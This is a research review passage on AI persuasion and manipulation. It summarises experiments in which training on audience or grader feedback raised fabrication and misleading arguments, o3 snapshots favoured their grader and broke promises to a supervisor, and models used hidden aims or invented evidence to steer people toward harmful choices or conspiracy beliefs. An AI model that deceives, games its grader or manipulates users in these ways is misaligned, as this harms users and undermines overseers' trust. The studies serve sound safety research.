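A business might not care what rating each customer gives, as long as its message beats a competitor's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win such contests. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions asked for persuasive text that stayed faithful to the source, so any fabrication went against the instructions.

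For each item, a model wrote two versions and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20, using short character sketches. The published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*, which suggests that the audience was not representative of the public.

El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate whichever version most of the audience preferred. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. GPT-4o then checked the models' output on 1,024 new items per task. The table gives the percentage of outputs that GPT-4o flagged.

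| Behaviour | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
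| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Of the 20 figures for trained models, 18 are higher than the corresponding figures before training. The most quoted result, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's disinformation rate on the same task fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent, which is still higher than the trained Qwen's.

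"Disinformation" is also a strong word for numbers or quantitative claims missing from the source, which is what GPT-4o was checking for. One flagged post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78. A post that blamed the wrong group for the bombing would have passed. The populism check looked for charged phrases such as "the system is broken", which a candidate may sincerely believe. The sales check comes closest to testing for deception in the ordinary sense. It was meant to catch claims like the one in a pitch that praised a watch case's soft silicone when the product description never mentioned silicone.

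For the sales and election tasks, the paper's abstract pairs gains and harms that come from different training runs. It reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the first comes from rejection fine-tuning and the second from text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning increased sales by 6.3 percent and misrepresentation by 5.7 percent, while text feedback increased sales by 5.9 percent and misrepresentation by 14.0 percent. For the election task, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes with increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen, which gained 2.4 percent under the training method that produced those increases. The social media figures are matched correctly.

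A gain of 6.3 means that the simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in an even contest. These gains are therefore not increases in sales or votes in the usual sense.

Large increases in misbehavior did not always come with many more wins. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 percent under rejection fine-tuning, the largest relative rise in the sales task, yet its pitches won only 50.08 percent of contests. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism rose again, by an average of 19 percent, and so did misrepresentation, by an average of 18 percent. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6 percent.

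The researchers then tested one of the trained models on people. They took 49 pairs of sales pitches, one from Llama before training and one from Llama after text feedback, and asked 38 participants which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, very close to the 55.9 percent it had won in simulation. This is good evidence that a simulated audience can predict what real people like in a sales pitch, but it doesn't show that people preferred deceptive pitches. GPT-4o had flagged only 2.6 percent of this model's output, so perhaps one or two of the 49 trained pitches contained a misrepresentation.

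### Evaluators with three minutes to spare

Researchers often cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) as evidence that feedback training can make a model mislead real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one model, Llama-2-7B, to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another, Deepseek-Coder-7B, to write programs.

The researchers used a preference model to reward the question-answering model. They tried two versions, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about these stories and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

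People then judged whether the outputs were correct, without knowing which came from a trained model. For the stories, 35 freelancers had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes each and could run the code. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their work more often and made more mistakes in judging it:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
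|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The untrained question-answering model also made up evidence, but often clumsily, and it sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented statistics sounded authoritative. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model deliberately trained to produce it, but here it did little better than guessing.

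Other researchers found problems with this experiment when they tried to build on it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code cut each story off after about 480 tokens (words or pieces of words), when the average story has about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that between 86 and 88 percent of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question, so the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The preference models that supplied the reward never saw the stories, so the reward could not have reflected whether an answer was right. About all the model could learn was to sound convincing. When the critics reran the training, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

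They then repeated the version that used Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both the model and the preference model the full story. They switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased.

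Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique. They point out that common training software cuts texts short and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They say they withheld the stories from the preference model because hurried human evaluators cannot check a long source either. Chandna and colleagues object that none of this appeared in the original paper.

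The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. People in the original experiment did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, so the result still shows that such training can mislead people, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF does so. The two experiments fit the theory's prediction that manipulation will be most common where a good answer is hard to produce and hard to check. Training produced persuasion when the model could not find the answer and its grader could not recognise it, but produced better answers when both had the full story.

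The critics accept the general danger, and Carroll also co-led the experiments with simulated therapy users. They agree that training on users' feedback has already led deployed products to mislead people. They doubt only how much we can infer from this experiment about training on the judgements of paid labellers, who have less of a stake in the answer and about whom the model usually has no information.

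### Siding with the grader

The models described so far each learned tricks that suit one kind of audience. A model could also learn a more general strategy: work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A grader here is whatever scores the model's output, whether a program that runs tests, a preference model or a monitor.

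Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to help its users and a model that wants a high score will do the same thing whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents that swapped the preferences. If R is the share of programs written with double quotation marks, then

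gap = R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double).

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference over the users'. The documents also have to include the users' preference, because a model that learned only the grader's might reasonably infer that users shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law on coding style. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. The gap changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two,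 and the researchers do not know why.

Quotation marks are harmless, so a second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the late snapshot had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It broke the promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a copy that had learned the reverse. The early snapshot's rates were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap widened from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

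The late snapshot broke its promise about 87 percent of the time even before it saw any documents. It began keeping its word because the documents led it to believe that the grader rewarded honesty, even though they also described a leadership that wanted the task done. A developer who saw only this honest behaviour could easily mistake it for a settled trait. The pattern also held in a second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to succeed.

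The researchers tested several other explanations for the trend, including that later snapshots are better at absorbing what they read, and found that none accounted for it. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please one particular party. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, except that a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. Finally, they applied it to models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the ordinary version and 86 in the cheating one. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it was 2 points in the ordinary version and 15 in the cheating one.

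The graders in this training run were not an audience of customers or voters, and the tests all involved computer code or office tasks. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the situations they tested, and note that a model trained on human ratings might pay more attention to its grader in conversation than in coding. If so, a chatbot that believed its raters liked reassurance might reassure users even when it had good reason to think they wanted the truth, but the study did not measure this.

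### How far small models and simulated audiences can take us

The obvious objection to most of this research is that the models were small and the audiences artificial. The models trained to please an audience mostly had 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny compared with commercial chatbots. Simulated people may also reward things that real people would not. In the adviser role, for instance, Williams and Carroll gave users who took the harmful step a good experience, which raised the ratings those users gave. They concede that this is unrealistic.

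El and Zou suggest that an audience simulated by a language model may favour text that resembles its own style. This may be a problem in three of Williams and Carroll's four roles, where the simulated user was the same Llama model that the chatbot started from. El and Zou also point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications, which might discourage a model from inventing things.

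Several results partly address this objection. Williams and Carroll found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. The o3 snapshots came from a major company's production training and also became more responsive to their grader. The simulated customers predicted real people's choices between sales pitches almost exactly. The therapy result does not depend on the simulated users being typical, because the chatbot learned to target vulnerable people even when 98 percent of users rewarded good advice. For the same to happen with real users, only a small minority would have to reward harmful encouragement, which is plausible.

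Greater ability could make specification gaming more or less likely. A stronger model has more ways to win approval honestly, as the rerun of the story experiment showed once the model could find the answers. But it may also be better at noticing which users respond to flattery, and at flattering them in ways a veto model would miss.

The experiments also barely test the theory's long-run claims. Nearly all the conversations lasted one or two exchanges. Williams and Carroll tried training over as many as ten steps, but the process was too unstable to produce more harm than the shorter version did. They blame the training method and expect better ones to make manipulation more effective, which is plausible but untested. None of these studies trained a large chatbot on real users' ratings and followed what happened to those users. The closest equivalents are commercial products, most famously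 the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

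## Experiments on people: how persuasive the models are

The training experiments mostly tested what a model learns to say to an audience. Researchers usually study how much such words change people's minds by telling a model to persuade someone and measuring the result.

In the standard design, a participant rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. They then exchange text messages with a model that has instructions to argue for the statement, and rate it again. Other participants, chosen at random, chat with a model about something unrelated or have no persuasive conversation at all. The effect is

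average rating after persuasion − average rating in the control group.

If the first group ends at 58 and the control group at 49, the effect is 9 percentage points. Comparing the groups excludes any change that would have happened anyway, such as people reconsidering because someone asked them twice.

The design measures the effect of a persuasive conversation that researchers arrange. It cannot show how often people would choose to have such a conversation. Researchers also cannot tell from the ratings whether people were rationally persuaded or manipulated, since either can change the ratings.

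### What makes a model more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. The researchers varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the person.

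| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Picking replies with a scoring model (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Picking replies with a scoring model (commercial models) | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The figure for computing power is a prediction for models larger than the best ones at the time. The effect of size was clearest among open models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way. Among commercial models, the later stages of training seemed to matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, although the two were probably the same size.

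The researchers also tried two ways of training models to persuade. Training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect. The second method trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o, so a group without much computing power could build a strong persuader.

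The instructions drew on eight strategies from research on political persuasion. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking sympathetic questions and listening) both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

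When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed.

### More persuasive, less accurate

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search check 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, but accuracy was lower in the most persuasive settings. When instructed to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 GPT-4o got 62 percent of its claims right, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. This version was also about 12.5 points less accurate than the August 2024 version. Using the scoring model to pick replies lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive combination of settings, 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average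 of 16 percent.

This matters for specification gaming because nobody had asked for false claims. The scoring model rated replies only by how far they would move a person's opinion, a proxy measured on people that takes no account of truth. Selecting replies by that score made the models more persuasive and, as a side effect, slightly less accurate. The models had been instructed to persuade, so this was not learned manipulation in the full sense. The larger drop in accuracy between the two versions of GPT-4o is harder to interpret, because outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed or why.

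The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive either, once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Science Media Centre Spain, which collected expert reactions to the paper, also stresses that the paper does not show that inaccurate information is more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of good ones. If so, the objective neither rewards nor discourages falsehood.

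### Debaters, canvassers and a speed limit

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with people who are unusually good at persuasion. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first three of the four studies, which tested opinions on British policy, the models were instructed to use facts and evidence.

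| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top entrants in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies that everyone argued about, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still beat them by 4.6 points. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

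The researchers then invited the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions. A custom tool let them talk with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The last row of the table compares them with the models in the same study. By the same measure, they had trailed the models by 6.0 points before the coaching.

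The models lost their lead when the researchers limited them to about the same length and speed as the debaters. A debater's typical reply was 54 words long and took 95 seconds, while a model without the limit produced 294 words in under a second. Under the limit, the models matched the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, and made about 12 claims per conversation, down from 37. The experiment doesn't show whether length or speed mattered more, because the limit changed both. But the number of claims also predicted how persuasive the human debaters were, which suggests that the models won by supplying more material rather than by understanding people better.

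Participants were poor at noticing when that material was wrong. Their sense that the other party had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). A developer therefore could not rely much on the audience to punish false claims.

The rules of the experiment may have favoured the models somewhat. Participants could not paste in prepared text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. The human persuaders were strangers to the people they were persuading, and canvassers may do better face to face. An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. The newer result may differ because it comes from stronger models using the most effective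 known strategy in fairly long conversations.

The fourth study measured donations. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Early reports of the study gave the figure as nearly three times. Claude's instructions were to explain concretely what a donation achieves, because earlier research had found that giving people a lot of information is less effective at getting them to take political action than at changing their opinions. The result shows that a model can influence behaviour as well as survey answers, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice.

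### Voters

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a policy they seldom think about. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether a model could shift views of candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with the largest effect among people who had opposed that candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

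Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs and around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The effect in Massachusetts was in double figures. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that across this research and the *Science* experiments, opposition voters often moved by 10 points or more. The pattern makes sense if information matters most when people have little of it, since few voters can have known as much about the psychedelics measure as about Donald Trump.

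A shift of 3 points measures movement along the scale, not the percentage of voters who changed sides. Somebody who moves from 20 to 24 still prefers the other candidate. Vargiu and Nai note that the effect is larger than that of the average political advertisement, but participants had agreed to read and answer the messages, and they heard no reply from the other campaign. Nature Asia (2025) points out that they also knew the AI would try to persuade them. That may have put some of them on their guard, so the experiment could understate how persuasive a model might be when used covertly.

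Lin and colleagues also found that factual claims were more persuasive than emotional appeals or direct calls to vote. Most of these claims were accurate, but models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. This happened in all three countries and with different models, even though the researchers told them to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest the cause may be an imbalance in the information the models learned.

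### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories

If persuasion depends on the number of claims, a model should be able to argue people into false beliefs as well as out of them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model instructed either to promote or to debunk it. The study had no control conversation because people in earlier experiments who talked about something else barely changed their beliefs.

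The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. The model raised participants' belief in a theory by 13.6 points when promoting it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when debunking it, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects (11.9 and 12.9 points) and followed the instruction to promote a theory in 97 percent of conversations. One participant was initially 49 percent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the model supplied invented evidence, that confidence rose to 99 percent. A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, lowered it to 10 percent.

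In these two experiments, people thought the promoting model had better arguments and was less adversarial than the debunking one. If a developer had used their ratings as a reward, training would have favoured the model that misled them. Costello and colleagues point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the debunker had to contradict them. The finding needs confirmation because debunking received higher ratings in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, which conflicts with its abstract.

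In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but the increase from promotion fell to 4.6 points. Part of this drop came from conversations in which the model did not promote the theory, often because the facts it presented led it to argue against the theory. In the rest, it could still raise belief by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Checking each claim separately would not catch this, because the deception lies in how the claims fit together.

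The fourth experiment compared four newer models that had permission to invent evidence. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.0 points, because in most conversations it ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. A capable model can refuse this kind of request and still be good at debunking, but the other three models' results show that developers do not always train for this.

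Some results favoured the truth. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16 percent of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved only 7 percent that far. Corrections also left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. However, these corrections came immediately after the misleading conversation, and few people who are misled in ordinary life are corrected so quickly.

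The effects of debunking and promotion differed most when the researchers asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. The proportion willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after debunking and rose by at most 8.8 points after promotion by any of the models. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe, so a campaign that relied on newly persuaded people to spread its message might achieve less than its organizers hoped.

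### How long the effects last

Several experiments contacted participants again after a month. In the *Science* experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained, and in the voter experiment, about a third of the effect remained. In Walter's *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), conversations with a model reduced polarisation over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points, and the effect persisted for a month.

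The longest follow-up points to much more fading. In September 2026, between 5 and 10 months after the original conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied. Among these people, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation study received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and their earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

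The 1.9 points that remained suggest that participants had not merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But one conversation in the spring would probably have little effect on an autumn election. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect. These experiments did not test that, although an eight-week experiment with covert persuasion, covered in the section on field experiments, found only a very small shift.

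### The dispute over personalisation

Many warnings about AI persuasion assume that a model will work out what moves each person and tailor its message to them. The best-known evidence for this is *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), which reports seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as outgoing and reserved. More outgoing participants tended to prefer the advertisement written for outgoing people. Participants' preferences also tended to match their personality for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. In a repeat of the study, the preference for matching advertisements largely persisted even when participants knew that an AI had tailored them to personality.

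In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages using facts about each reader, such as age, gender and party. These messages changed people's opinions, but no more than generic ones did. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring.

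Teeny and Matz objected in a letter that GPT-4 had hardly personalised the messages, and that simple demographic facts are a poor substitute for a psychological profile. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted that the personalisation had been slight and that better methods might work. But they noted that political campaigns have access to demographic facts, but seldom to personality scores. They also pointed out that they had measured changes in opinion, unlike several of the studies on the other side.

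This last difference probably explains much of the disagreement. People can prefer one advertisement to another without changing their minds about the product. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) also relied on ratings. It found that people judged political advertisements more persuasive if the text matched their personality. Such ratings can fail to predict behaviour. In the charitable-giving experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's conversational style changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

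The iPhone study compared a matching advertisement with a mismatched one rather than a neutral one, so its result could come partly from people disliking the mismatched advertisement. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), which tested appeals for donations, provides some evidence for this. Mismatched appeals did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while matching appeals did better than generic ones in only one.

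The *Science* experiment had enough participants to detect a very small benefit from tailoring, which smaller studies could easily miss. Its models received people's initial opinions and their reasons for holding them, and some also used nine demographic and political facts. Tailoring added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1. The format may have reduced the effect, because even a model without a profile could respond to what the person wrote. The experiment did not use personality profiles, so it did not test whether the kind of tailoring Matz and colleagues favour would change more minds.

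An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, as it did in the business-plan example. A gain of 0.4 points could mean 20 points for one person in fifty and nothing for the rest. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think their results fit theories that people respond to messages in broadly similar ways. But their participants were discussing public policy, whereas Williams and Carroll's chatbot learned to single out simulated users like Pedro, who was asking for help with an addiction.

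## Experiments on people: manipulation and deception

In the persuasion experiments, the model usually argued openly for a position. To study manipulation, researchers have to give the model an aim that may conflict with the participant's interests, or hide something important from the participant, such as the model's aim or the fact that it is a machine.

### More manipulative replies, but seldom more effect

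Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read on-screen cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. For half of these people, the researchers also told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, they gave it no tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

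Participants then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and give part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a $1 bonus on their plan. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial pack. Participants learned only at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

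A second language model measured propensity by checking Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when it had only the covert goal. A business that gives a chatbot only a sales target might therefore get some manipulation it didn't ask for. However, the control group did not talk to an AI, so the study did not measure how often Gemini uses these cues without a covert goal.

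In the policy experiments, people who received more than three times as many manipulative cues as others did not change their minds more often. This suggests that the cues were not the main reason people changed their minds. The table shows the statistically significant differences.

| Subject | Gemini with only a covert goal, compared with cards | Gemini told to manipulate, compared with cards | Told to manipulate, compared with covert goal only |
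|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people strengthened their view, switched sides or agreed to sign a petition | The same | No difference |
| Finance | More people strengthened their view, switched sides or staked their bonus | The same | More people strengthened their view |
| Health | Fewer people strengthened their view | More people switched sides | More people switched sides |

On policy questions, the explicit instructions therefore increased Gemini's propensity to manipulate, measured by counting cues, but not its efficacy, measured by changes in opinion. A developer that only counted cues would conclude that the instructions made Gemini much more dangerous. Google uses this test in its safety framework for new models.

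The efficacy figures also include the effects of ordinary persuasion. Gemini had its strongest effects in finance, where Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may simply have helped people engage with the details of the funds. In health, Gemini did worse than the cards when it had only a covert goal, and participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable than in the other subjects. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they included purported quotes from focus group members.

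Some cues may backfire. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's side if it had appealed to their fear or guilt, and more likely if it had maligned other people or encouraged distrust of their surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

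Results from India differed from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and US did not differ significantly from each other in 9 of 14. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action in the policy and health experiments, although fewer had strengthened their views. These comparisons pooled people from different conditions, so they show that people in India responded differently to the tasks, but not that Gemini influenced them more.

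### Advisers with a hidden interest

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment with clearly wrong options, whereas Akbulut and colleagues did not make either side of a question clearly wrong for the participant. In the experiment, 233 people considered someone else's problem, such as which fitness tracker to buy on a budget or how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each problem came with four options, one of which was best for the person described. The others included a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, a tracker with costly subscription fees, and blaming oneself for the conflict.

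Participants rated the options, talked with one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral version tried to help. The researchers gave the manipulative version a hidden aim by putting a points system in its prompt. It would earn 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third version had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics. The points resemble a training reward, but the researchers used them only to instruct the model to manipulate users, not to train it.

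For purchases, the odds that people rated the targeted harmful option above the best one were 5.24 times as high with the manipulative version as with the neutral one, and 7.96 times as high with the version that had the list of tactics. For emotional problems, the figures were 5.52 and 5.71. For example, if 10 percent of people preferred the harmful option after talking to the neutral version, multiplying the odds by 5.24 would raise that share to about 37 percent.

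The researchers found no clear evidence that the list of tactics helped overall, which fits the policy results from Gemini. A capable model with a hidden aim apparently needs little instruction in tactics. But participants were only rating choices for an imaginary person, and they lost nothing by following bad advice.

The University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which participants did earn less if they chose badly. Fabian Herweg and colleagues asked 3,700 people to set up a savings plan with one of two funds. Both funds tracked the same fictional stock index. Each had the lower price on one of two fees, but for any given contribution one fund was cheaper overall.

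Without advice, about 64 percent of participants chose the better fund. That share rose to 87 percent when a chatbot recommended it and fell to 34 percent when a chatbot had instructions to recommend the worse fund. Human advisers had less influence in both directions. The result would count as manipulation even under Tarsney's demanding definition, because nobody who had worked out the fees would endorse paying more for the same index.

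Bad advice also swayed participants who chose to invest larger amounts, who tended to know more about finance. More than 87 percent of them picked the better fund unaided, but fewer than half did after misleading advice from the chatbot. Telling some participants that their chatbot belonged to a bank that might profit from their choice did not measurably reduce its influence, so disclosure rules may do little to protect customers. Among people who invested small amounts, good advice from the neutrally presented chatbot raised the share who chose correctly from 28 percent to more than 74 percent.

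### A week of friendly texting

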